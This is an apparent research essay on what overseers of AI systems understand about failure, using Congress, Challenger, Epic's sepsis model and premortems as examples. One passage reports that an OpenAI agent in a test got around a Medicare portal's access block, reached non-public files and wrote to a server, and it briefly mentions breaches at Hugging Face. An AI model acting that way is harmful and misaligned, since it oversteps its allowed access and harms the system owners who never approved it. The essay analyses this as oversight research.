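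Wagstaff observed in the earlier slides that Congress worries about the same AI topics as everyone else, including safety, bias, deception, copyright and elections. But people who list the same topics, like people who give the same trust score, can hold very different beliefs. A senator who worries about bias may imagine a programmer writing a prejudiced rule, and propose a ban on using race as an input. Another may know that a system can pick up bias from its training data even when race is not an input, and propose testing its results for different groups.

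Wagstaff describes two cases about lawyers that show how specific such gaps can be. One group said it had failed to believe that a piece of technology could make up court cases. Another, in January 2026, had checked that the first citations were accurate and assumed the rest would be too. The second group knew enough to check, but expected a system that had been right several times to keep being right. A legislator who had heard only that chatbots "sometimes make things up" could easily write a rule requiring lawyers to check a sample.

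She also describes a setting where senators might have been franker than at a hearing. In late 2023 the Senate held nine AI forums where only senators and staff could come to listen. Each forum had 20 or more experts, compared with about three witnesses at a committee hearing. People are probably more willing to ask a basic question when no voters are watching.

Reporting from mid-2026 suggests that staff still felt unprepared. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that congressional aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction. These aides know they need help, but the legislators they work for may not realise that they need it too. Hammond's organisation runs a training programme for such staff, so he knows the problem well but also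 has a reason to stress it.

According to Transformer, briefings from AI companies fill much of the gap. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants someone independent who can help legislators "understand what they're not being told." Such an adviser would help with blind spots, because a company's briefing can be accurate and still leave out the failure that matters most. The Office of Technology Assessment produced some 750 reports for Congress in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A newer team at the GAO, which Kosar calls "better than nothing," does some of the same work with more than 100 staff.

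### Demonstrations

Another way to teach lawmakers about AI is to demonstrate it on them. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes how two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, do this through their non-profit, CivAI. They take public information about a person, such as a LinkedIn profile, and generate personalised phishing emails, compromising images and false news stories. At an event in Sacramento in May 2025, they cloned the voice and image of Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California State Assembly, with his permission. They don't recommend particular laws.

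Lowenthal called the presentation "a wake-up call". Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, has given the demonstration to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties. He said more people now tell him, "Oh wow, I really get it now." These reactions are encouraging, but nobody tested what the audiences understood before and after. The audiences may have overestimated their understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did when they thought they understood zippers and locks before having to explain them.

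The deepfake demonstrations probably address a gap, since few people in Li and colleagues' survey thought of malicious use. A legislator who has heard a machine imitate her voice is unlikely to forget that fraudsters could do the same. But a deepfake works as its user intends, so she learns nothing from it about failures such as a benefits chatbot giving an honest resident the wrong income limit. She might also come away thinking that AI is dangerous mainly in the hands of criminals.

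### Executives, as their engineers describe them

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. A common answer was that leaders had misunderstood the problem or explained it badly. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* gives RAND's example of a company that wants an algorithm to set a product's price. The leaders want the price with the best profit margin, but the engineers haven't been told this and may build an algorithm that picks the price that sells the most items.

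The project could look like a success while earning the company less profit than possible. Suppose an item costs $6 to make, and the company can sell 100 a week at $8 or 70 a week at $10. An algorithm that maximises sales will choose $8, for a weekly profit of $200, although $10 would yield $280. The algorithm has done what its designers asked, and a report on its accuracy at predicting sales would not show the lost profit.

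The engineers also thought that leaders misjudged their data. *AI Apocalypse*, a trade blog's account of the study, quotes one engineer who said in an interview, "They think they have great data because they get weekly sales reports." Sales figures that are fine for an accountant may be useless for training a model. For instance, a shopping site may record which links customers click but not which other products were on the screen, so a model can't learn what customers saw and rejected. Interviewees also blamed sales pitches for leaders' inflated expectations, including the belief that a project would take weeks when it needed months.

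All of this evidence comes from employees describing their bosses. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most interviewees were engineers without management roles, so the results may put too much blame on leaders. The engineers also blamed their own profession for pursuing new technology where a few simple rules would have worked, which makes them somewhat more credible. Still, an executive might describe the same project differently, and might be right that the engineers never explained what data they needed.

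RAND also studied a different kind of failure from most research on overseers. Its interviewees described projects that never delivered what the company wanted. By that standard, a hiring tool that saves money but rejects good applicants over 50 could count as a success. An executive who has learned from several abandoned projects may still know very little about how a working system could hurt somebody.

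Headline figures about AI failure blur this distinction further. RAND cited estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, reported that technology shares fell sharply after that report appeared, although the reasons for the failures had less to do with the technology itself. The fall in share prices can't show what investors thought had gone wrong. Some may have concluded that AI doesn't work and others that companies were using it badly, while some may have sold only because they expected others to sell.

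### How funders weigh evidence

Development agencies often fund programmes from far away, and economists have studied how their staff respond to evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly mid-level government officials, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. The questions were about school meals and cash payments to families, so any lesson for AI is an extrapolation.

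Participants first predicted how much a programme would raise school enrolment, by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had predicted, some with wide margins of error and some with narrow ones, and predicted again. Vivalt and Coville compared the change with this rule:

$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + k\,(\text{result} - \text{old belief}), \qquad k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{result}}}$$

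Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the variance of the person's first prediction, which is larger when she is less sure, and $v_{\text{result}}$ is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects an increase of 3 percentage points and a study finds 5. If the two variances are equal, $k$ is 0.5 and she should move to 4. If the study's variance is three times hers, $k$ is 0.25 and she should move only to 3.5.

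Policymakers began with higher and more certain expectations than researchers, though they said they knew less about the programmes. Participants overall changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the margins of error. In a simulation with six new studies, someone with these biases would expect an increase of 4.5 points, where Bayes' rule gives 4.1, and their 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The biases did not differ significantly between the professions.

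The data behind these findings are noisy. A person who moves towards a result without overshooting it has a $k$ between 0 and 1, and only 55% of the estimates fell in that range. When Vivalt and Coville kept only those estimates, the difference between responses to good and bad news was no longer significant. The evidence that people neglected margins of error also varied with which answers the researchers included.

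The direction is still notable because it contrasts with the chatbot experiments, in which people revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than a right one. Those participants had no stake in the chatbot, whereas development officials presumably want their programmes to work. An agency that has already announced an AI programme may be more like the officials, and give a promising pilot more weight than a disappointing one.

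The same people took uncertainty more seriously when real money was involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide a small fund between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one participant's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error for cash payments gave 8.4 percentage points less of the fund to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. So a funder may hold an overconfident belief and still pay for a test if one is among her options.

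In another part of the study, people responded more sensibly to precision when they saw the sample size instead of an equivalent margin of error. Vendors could easily report the sample size. If a chatbot gets 90% of 50 test questions right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%. With 5,000 questions, the range narrows to between 89% and 91%. A grant-maker who sees only "90% accurate" can't tell these cases apart, but seeing "45 out of 50" might prompt her to ask for a larger test.

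None of these studies recorded what board members, investors or grant-makers think would make a particular AI system fail. Even *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025) uses answers from a survey of 129 state legislators to study how AI policy becomes partisan. As the issue becomes more partisan, legislators' answers about AI risk may increasingly reflect their party's position, much as beliefs about spray cans partly reflected concern about the climate.

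## Failures in which approvers and engineers saw different risks

Researchers have rarely asked the people who approved a system and the people who built it about the same risk. Accident investigators sometimes do, because they can question both groups and read what each wrote before the accident.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from leaking through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. If management's estimate were right,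 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman's most detailed comparison concerns the three main engines. The inquiry interviewed managers and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and spoke informally to engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, and to an independent engineer who advised NASA. The table shows their estimates of the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail.

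| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Risk estimates from engineers at Rocketdyne, which sold the engine, were closer to management's than to those of the engineers at Marshall, so technical knowledge can't explain the whole spread.

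Feynman made a rough estimate himself. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with about 16 serious failures. Only three of those came in the second half of that time, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, which gives

$$\frac{500}{250{,}000} = \frac{1}{500}$$

per engine per mission. The shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he took 1 in 500 as a minimum for the whole mission, before adding the known problems that nobody had solved.

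For the boosters, Feynman used figures from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. For a manned vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

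Officials also pointed to NASA's record. Shuttles had flown 24 times before the accident without a loss. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of such a run was

$$0.99^{24} \approx 79\%$$

and if the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. Either estimate made 24 safe flights likely, so the record gave managers little reason to prefer theirs.

The condition of the O-rings after earlier flights was better evidence. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If an ordinary load cracks a new bridge's beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

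Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have given their figure to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, or may have sincerely believed it, in which case they had hardly communicated with their own engineers. The managers' mental model differed from the engineers' only if they believed the figure. An official estimate, like the senators' remarks at public hearings, may not reflect what the person giving it believes.

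### Vaughan's rival account

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. In her account, managers and engineers together came to accept damage to the shuttle's booster joints. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this happened. Engineers would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the fixes seemed to work, and NASA began to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

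Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, rejects the comparison because the people involved had analysed the damage and concluded that it was safe to fly. In *System Effects*, written after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, she points out that every mission produced anomalies in many parts, so O-ring erosion did not stand out then as it does now.

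The accounts conflict less than they seem. Engineers and managers did disagree before Challenger's last launch, when engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade managers. But both groups had accepted O-ring erosion for years before that. Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the accident, when they may have found it easier to give a figure like 1 in 300 than they would have a year earlier.

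If Vaughan is right, mental models interviews in 1985 might have found few errors in the managers' understanding, because an expert diagram drawn with the engineers would probably have included the same mistake. A diagram drawn with the government's scientists in Cumbria would probably have had the same problem. To notice the danger, a researcher would have had to ask why a seal that should never erode was eroding.

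### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) thought that doubt about a technology is lowest among people who are committed to it but don't take part in making it. Those who build it have many doubts because they know its weaknesses at first hand, and outsiders have many doubts too, particularly if they favour a rival technology. The "trough" is the dip in the middle of the curve when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the builders.

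Much of MacKenzie's evidence came from the history of nuclear missile guidance, the subject of his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. According to a course essay published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the book describes people who used doubts about the missiles' accuracy to argue for manned bombers, radio guidance or larger warheads. So at least some of the doubters had a competing weapon to promote. MacKenzie drew the curve as a sketch of a pattern he saw in several pieces of research, so we can't use it to judge how deep the trough is.

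Funders and programme managers are likely to be in the trough. They have staked money or a reputation on the technology, and they learn about it from reports by people who want the work to continue. Doubts can also disappear as they pass up through management. If each of three layers passes on half the doubts it hears, only one in eight reaches the top. The city manager who championed the benefits chatbot may therefore be more confident in it than the vendor's engineers or a council member who voted against it.

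Feynman's figures only partly fit MacKenzie's account. Marshall's engineers were far more doubtful than the managers they reported to, as that account would predict. But Rocketdyne's engineers, who built the engine, estimated the risk to be about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did.

People who doubt a system less than its builders do are overconfident only if the builders' doubts are justified, and Myanna Lahsen questioned whether builders are always the best judges. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings. It is also hard to say how far any scientist is from building a given model, because several groups contribute to it and many scientists both build and use models.

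One possible reason is that climate modellers get little decisive feedback. *Sociology and Climate Change after Kyoto* (Yearley, 2009) explains that nobody can wait for the future to test a climate model, and that comparing the model with the past is a weak test because modellers used knowledge of the past to build it. An engineer who finds a cracked turbine blade learns about her mistake much sooner.

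AI systems similarly blur the line between builders and users. A vendor that builds its product on another company's model could be in the trough itself, so its engineers may give honest but overly optimistic answers when a city asks about the risks.

### The Epic sepsis model

A developer's figures for a widely used hospital algorithm differed considerably from those of outside researchers. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, developed a machine-learning system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from data such as test results and medication. Many US hospitals were already using it when outside researchers published a critical evaluation in 2021.

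Researchers often judge such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ignoring ties, this is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{sepsis}} > \text{score}_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* states that Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, without a single best estimate. Three independent studies, covering 922,754 cases, gave a combined score of 0.65.

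The combined figure hides large differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some hospitals may therefore have got roughly the performance that Epic's figures led them to expect. An executive couldn't have known without a local test whether her hospital would be one of them.

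A hospital also can't work out from AUROC alone how many alerts its nurses will get. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at its standard settings and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Suppose 70 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of them and miss the other 47, and it would also flag about 170 patients who didn't have sepsis.

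The evaluation method can also change the result. The model updates each patient's score repeatedly, and many researchers judge it by the highest score during the stay. If a patient without sepsis gets 100 scores and one is too high, these researchers count the patient as a false alarm, while researchers who judge each score separately count one error and 99 correct results. So the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones doesn't by itself show that Epic misled anyone.

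Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the first version's combined figure. But most alerts can still be false when few patients have sepsis. If 2% of patients have it, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else, the share of its alerts that are correct is

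$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 14\%$$

The researchers found a low share of correct alerts, a heavy burden on staff, and large differences between institutions. They recommend that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts. A board that had learned only that the first version was "inaccurate" might take the better AUROC as proof that the problem was solved.

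These evaluations measured the model, not the beliefs of the executives who approved it. The second version's evaluators note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them internally. Some executives may have assumed that a model that worked elsewhere would work for them. Others may have wanted a test but lacked the staff to run one, a problem that also came up in the procurement interviews.

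### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but the government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data.

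OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while looking for misbehaviour by its models. On 10 September it notified the agency that runs the portal by sending a message to a public mailbox. The government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

People at OpenAI had authority over the agent. The Australian officials had authority over the portal, but they had never approved the agent and had no contract in which to set conditions for it. Officials in their position need to think in advance about other people's AI systems as well as their own.

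OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend," but this doesn't show what the people who approved the test expected. They may have had a blind spot and never imagined that an agent would try to get around a refusal. Or they may have considered this and judged it unlikely, or relied on a safeguard that failed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra, but evidence of the approvers' expectations would have to come from OpenAI's records from before 18 June, such as a risk assessment for the test.

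### Hindsight and missing successes

People who know how events turned out find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge earlier decisions. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentions that OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The admission came after the agent had entered the Medicare portal, but someone reading about both incidents now could easily mistake the Hugging Face breach for a public warning that OpenAI ignored.

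Hindsight can distort witnesses' memories too. An engineer who had a vague worry before an accident may later remember it as a clear prediction, while a manager has reasons to remember hearing nothing. Documents from before the decision are more reliable, though people may have written them to reassure someone. The NASA document with the claim about a probability "very close to 1.0" dates from February 1985, almost a year before the accident.

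Investigators also rarely examine projects that went well. Suppose managers are more optimistic than engineers on 80% of projects, and this has no effect on which ones fail. An investigator who studied only failures would still find this difference in optimism in about 80% of them, and could easily mistake it for a cause. She would also have to study successful projects to find out whether the difference is more common in failures.

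Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. He found that NASA had gradually relaxed its safety rules for them, much as it had for the boosters. The lax rules, and the large gap between managers' and engineers' estimates of risk, therefore also existed where no accident had happened.

He also found that the shuttle's software group had kept its standards. A separate team checked the developers' work, looking for faults as if it were a customer receiving the finished product. The team treated any error as very serious and investigated how it had arisen. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests. Tests may be the reason a system has gone a long time without trouble, but that record can easily make people think the tests are unnecessary.

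Epic also sells a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 from one site, and the meta-analysis put the combined figure from five outside studies at 0.70, though three of those studies had serious weaknesses. An executive who relied on Epic's figure for this model would have been roughly right, but someone who knew only the sepsis story might conclude that developers' figures are always far too high.

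Approvers could make such cases more informative by recording their expectations in advance. Before signing a contract, a hospital board could write down how it expects the system to fail and how likely each failure is. The board could produce this record by holding a premortem, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why, and could keep it whether or not the system later failed.

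## Whether questioning overseers before approval could reveal blind spots

A hospital board that writes down how it expects a system to fail can check its list after a failure. Someone could also read the list before the board signs anything and look for what it leaves out. The case for doing this rests on four premises:

1. Overseers have beliefs about how an AI system could fail, and these affect what they approve and on what conditions.
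2. Elicitation can capture those beliefs.
3. Experts know enough about how the system fails to provide a standard for comparison.
4. An overseer who learns of a gap can close it or work around it before approval.

Questioning helps only when all four conditions hold. If each held for 80% of purchases, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 41% ($0.8^4$).

No published study seems to have tested the whole argument, or even scored approvers' mental models of an AI system before the system went into use.

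### The nearest attempt

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, proposed that people who make safety decisions should write a "Personal Understanding Statement" setting out what they understand so that others can challenge it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked out what the statement would contain. The decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision. She must support her claim to understand the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and her reasons for choosing it over the alternatives.

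Tests would then check whether she can explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. In one test, she would have to find the flaw in a plausible argument produced by software. In another, she would defend the safety argument without using software.

The team tried the method on an invented robotics company whose chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent. Four people played the safety experts and the decision-maker over 12 weeks. They devised tests for the decision-maker but never gave them to anyone, so we don't know whether the tests measure understanding. Preparing the statements did force team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a safety argument they had helped write. This is encouraging, but people who volunteer to develop such a method are probably more willing than most to admit gaps.

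Two related papers assess people other than the person who signs the contract. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a scale for rating how thoroughly a team has considered risks and harms, and *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) studied the concerns of developers who build on existing models.

### Whether beliefs change decisions

Some overseers' beliefs probably affect their decisions. The city team that never discussed inaccuracy with its chatbot vendor is a likely example. But little evidence links beliefs to approvals. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* found that beliefs affect adoption, though this applies more to users than approvers because its interviewers were particularly interested in people who work closely with AI models to make decisions. In the climate survey, knowing how long carbon dioxide stays in the air didn't predict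 support for acting now.

An official's beliefs also matter less if the vendor won't disclose test results or her superiors can overrule her. An interviewer could start by asking whether she has the authority to refuse the purchase. If she doesn't, the interviewer should probably talk to someone who does.

### Catching gaps without hiding them

Suppose a county official is deciding whether to buy a benefits chatbot. The experts' diagram has 20 concepts, and she lacks 6 of them. In an open interview, she mentions 9 of the 14 she knows. The researcher flags the 11 concepts she didn't mention as possible gaps, and 6 of them are real gaps.

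He then asks her directly about each of the 11 flagged concepts. She recognises 4 of the 5 she knew but hadn't mentioned, so he removes those flags. But when he asks whether she has considered that vendor updates could change the chatbot's answers, she says "yes, of course", although she hadn't. She does the same with one other concept, and he removes those two flags as well.

| | After the open interview | After the prompts |
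|---|---|---|
| Concepts flagged as gaps | 11 | 5 |
| Flags that are right | 6 (55%) | 4 (80%) |
| Known concepts flagged by mistake | 5 | 1 |
| Real gaps with no flag | 0 | 2 |

The prompts made the list look more accurate, but they hid a third of her gaps. Which list is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $c$ be the cost of briefing her on one concept and $m$ the cost of missing a real gap. Briefing her on all 11 costs $11c$, while briefing her on the 5 that remain costs $5c + 2m$. The longer list is cheaper when

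$$11c < 5c + 2m, \quad \text{or} \quad m > 3c$$

If a briefing takes ten minutes per concept, the longer list is worth using whenever missing a gap would be worse than losing half an hour of the overseer's time. Missing one almost certainly would be worse for a chatbot that advises people about food benefits. But in a long briefing, she may stop paying attention before she reaches the part she needs.

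The researcher could also make it harder for the overseer to just agree by asking what she would expect to happen to the chatbot's accuracy after an update, and how she would find out. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to make predictions will be especially important to test, and predictions are harder to fake than agreement.

He could also mix six invented failure modes in with the real ones. If she claims to have considered two of them, he can guess that she agrees to about a third of the things she doesn't know. Four real gaps still have flags, so the total is probably about

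$$\frac{4}{1 - 1/3} = 6$$

He can infer from this that roughly two gaps are hidden, but not which two. The inference also assumes that his invented failures sound as plausible as the real ones, and he would have to tell her afterwards which ones he made up.

The researcher should also ask how sure she is of her answers, because a gap that she already knows about isn't a blind spot.

### An incomplete standard

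AI specialists don't have a complete list of failure modes to compare an official's beliefs with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that there is no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. According to the paper, specialists in nuclear power and aerospace can usually give a complete list of failure modes in advance. Specialists can't do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is also little data on harm that AI has caused, which makes it hard to check whether a risk model is right.

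Both groups are mainly concerned with catastrophic or society-wide risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts have more evidence about a benefits chatbot than about these risks, because many of the chatbot's likely failures are already documented.

Questioning an official against an incomplete list of failure modes can still reveal gaps in her knowledge. For example, the list might include vendor updates, which she had never considered. But a perfect score doesn't mean she has no gaps. If the chatbot has 25 important failure modes and the experts know of 20, an official who knows only those 20 is missing 5.

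Overseers may be especially likely to share the experts' blind spots, because they often learn about a system from the same people. Suppose the official has attended three presentations by the vendor, and the researcher builds his diagram with the vendor's engineers. Her answers will match the diagram well, and neither of them will notice what the engineers missed. The same might have happened at NASA before the *Challenger* accident. Recruiting experts with no connection to the vendor would help, as would adding failures reported by users of similar systems.

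### Closing the gap, or working around it

Briefings usually improve knowledge, but studies haven't shown that they lead officials to make better decisions for other people. Research on peer review gives some reason for pessimism. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, one journal inserted nine major errors into each of three reports of medical trials and sent them to 607 of its reviewers. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three reports.

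Reviewers presumably know much more about medical trials than most officials know about AI, and their job was to look for mistakes. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* says that training and mentoring schemes for reviewers have also had little impact.

The official's task is easier than the reviewers' in one respect, because they had to find unknown errors and she would be told about a specific gap in her thinking about one product. If the researcher tells her that updates could change the chatbot's answers and suggests a contract clause requiring notice of updates, she may not have to spot anything new.

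She also doesn't need to understand everything. Barrett and colleagues would have her list what she doesn't understand and say whether her decision depends on it. She might not know how the chatbot searches its source documents, but that wouldn't matter if the city had tested its answers. Her decision does depend on knowing who will correct an outdated document. If she doesn't know, she has to find out, rely on someone she has good reason to trust, or hold off on approving the chatbot.

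If experts already have a list of 20 failure modes, they could instead give it to every official and skip the interview. That may well be the better choice when the list is short and the product is simple. *RiskLens* (2026) describes tools that make this easier. One of them, Farsight, finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a designer is building. An official could perhaps use a similar tool to look up incidents that resemble her purchase.

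An interview is worth the extra effort when a false belief would make the official ignore the list, as the city manager might if she expects her chatbot to correct itself. The experts can also use an interview to learn things that the official knows and they don't.

### Answers for the record

People interviewed about radon had little reason to hide what they didn't know. An official deciding whether to buy an AI system has a reason, because an admission that she never considered that it could give wrong answers could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. She might memorise a list of risks before the interview. She may play down her doubts if she wants the purchase to go ahead, or name every risk she has heard of if she is afraid of blame. The researcher would then learn what she wants on record rather than what she expects to happen.

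Jim Miller and Todd Rosenblum used premortems to examine US defence plans. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) warns that opponents inside the government could use the results to attack a plan, and that even news of a premortem could leak to the press or Congress. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

Their solution conflicts with the idea that a board should write down its expectations so it can learn from them later, and with the Personal Understanding Statement, which auditors are supposed to be able to read. An official who has to sign a statement that her understanding is sufficient has an obvious reason to conclude that it is. An outside researcher could compromise by keeping individual answers confidential and giving the panel only a combined list of gaps, though in some places public-records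 laws might apply even to that list.

### Small panels and their advisers

An approval panel may have only five members, so the researcher can interview everyone and doesn't need a questionnaire. What he needs to know is whether anyone on the panel would raise a particular problem. If each member has a 40% chance of knowing about it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

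$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

This is probably too optimistic. Members of a panel often have similar backgrounds, so they tend to know the same things. The one person who sees a problem may also keep quiet or, as in some of the English hospital networks, score only the criteria in their own field.

Advisers also complicate the scoring. If an official doesn't know that training data can differ from local data, but her chief data officer does and will check, her ignorance may do no harm. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of reliance on an adviser "warranted deference". The official has to know what part the argument plays in her decision and why she can trust the person who understands it, but she doesn't have to reconstruct it herself.

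The researcher can test this by asking who would check the training data, whether that person has agreed to do it, and what would happen if the check went badly. An official who answers "IT handles that" may be relying on a department that looks only at security. In large organisations the chain of reliance can be long. Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who relies on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could show that this trust is justified.

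### Premortems

Besides interviews, a premortem can get people to think about failure before they approve a system. A leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down possible reasons alone, and then they take turns reading one aloud until the team has recorded them all. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that this makes people who are heavily invested in a project less reckless and lets members raise weaknesses they might otherwise have been too polite to mention.

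The evidence for premortems is encouraging but less impressive than their reputation. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 experiment behind this claim produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons.

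Collins also describes an experiment by Veinott and others in which 178 students assessed a flu-epidemic lockdown plan. Premortems reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a fall in confidence in a smaller experiment with 53 students. When 43 students did premortems either alone or in groups, it found no significant difference between the two. These falls in confidence are useful only if the students were overconfident.

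Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* tested something closer to a search for blind spots. According to Collins's summary, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to identify risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Judges rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. However, these participants knew a lot about engineering projects, and a city council would start with much less knowledge.

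Some of the advantage of premortems may also come from their structure rather than from imagining a failure. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the type of audit team discussions*, asked groups of auditors to list ways that a client could have committed fraud. Groups that did a premortem listed more than groups that simply talked, but so did groups that got guidelines for brainstorming. The more potential frauds auditors listed, the less likely they thought fraud was. Perhaps the last few were so hard to think of that fraud began to seem far-fetched. A panel that lists many possible failures could likewise be reassured by the exercise.

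Thinking of a failure also doesn't mean people will do anything about it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident but more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results. An official who predicts that the chatbot will fail because "the vendor changed something" has also named an outside cause, but she can write a contract clause about it.

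A premortem can bring out things that people know but haven't mentioned, without telling them what the experts have in mind, so it could be a good addition to an open interview. It can't supply a failure mode that nobody in the room has heard of. Suppose the county official does a premortem before the researcher asks any specific questions, and it brings out 3 of the 5 concepts that she knew but hadn't mentioned. He would then have 8 flags, of which 6 are right, and no hidden gaps. Nobody seems to have tried this with approvers of AI.

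### Formal hazard analysis

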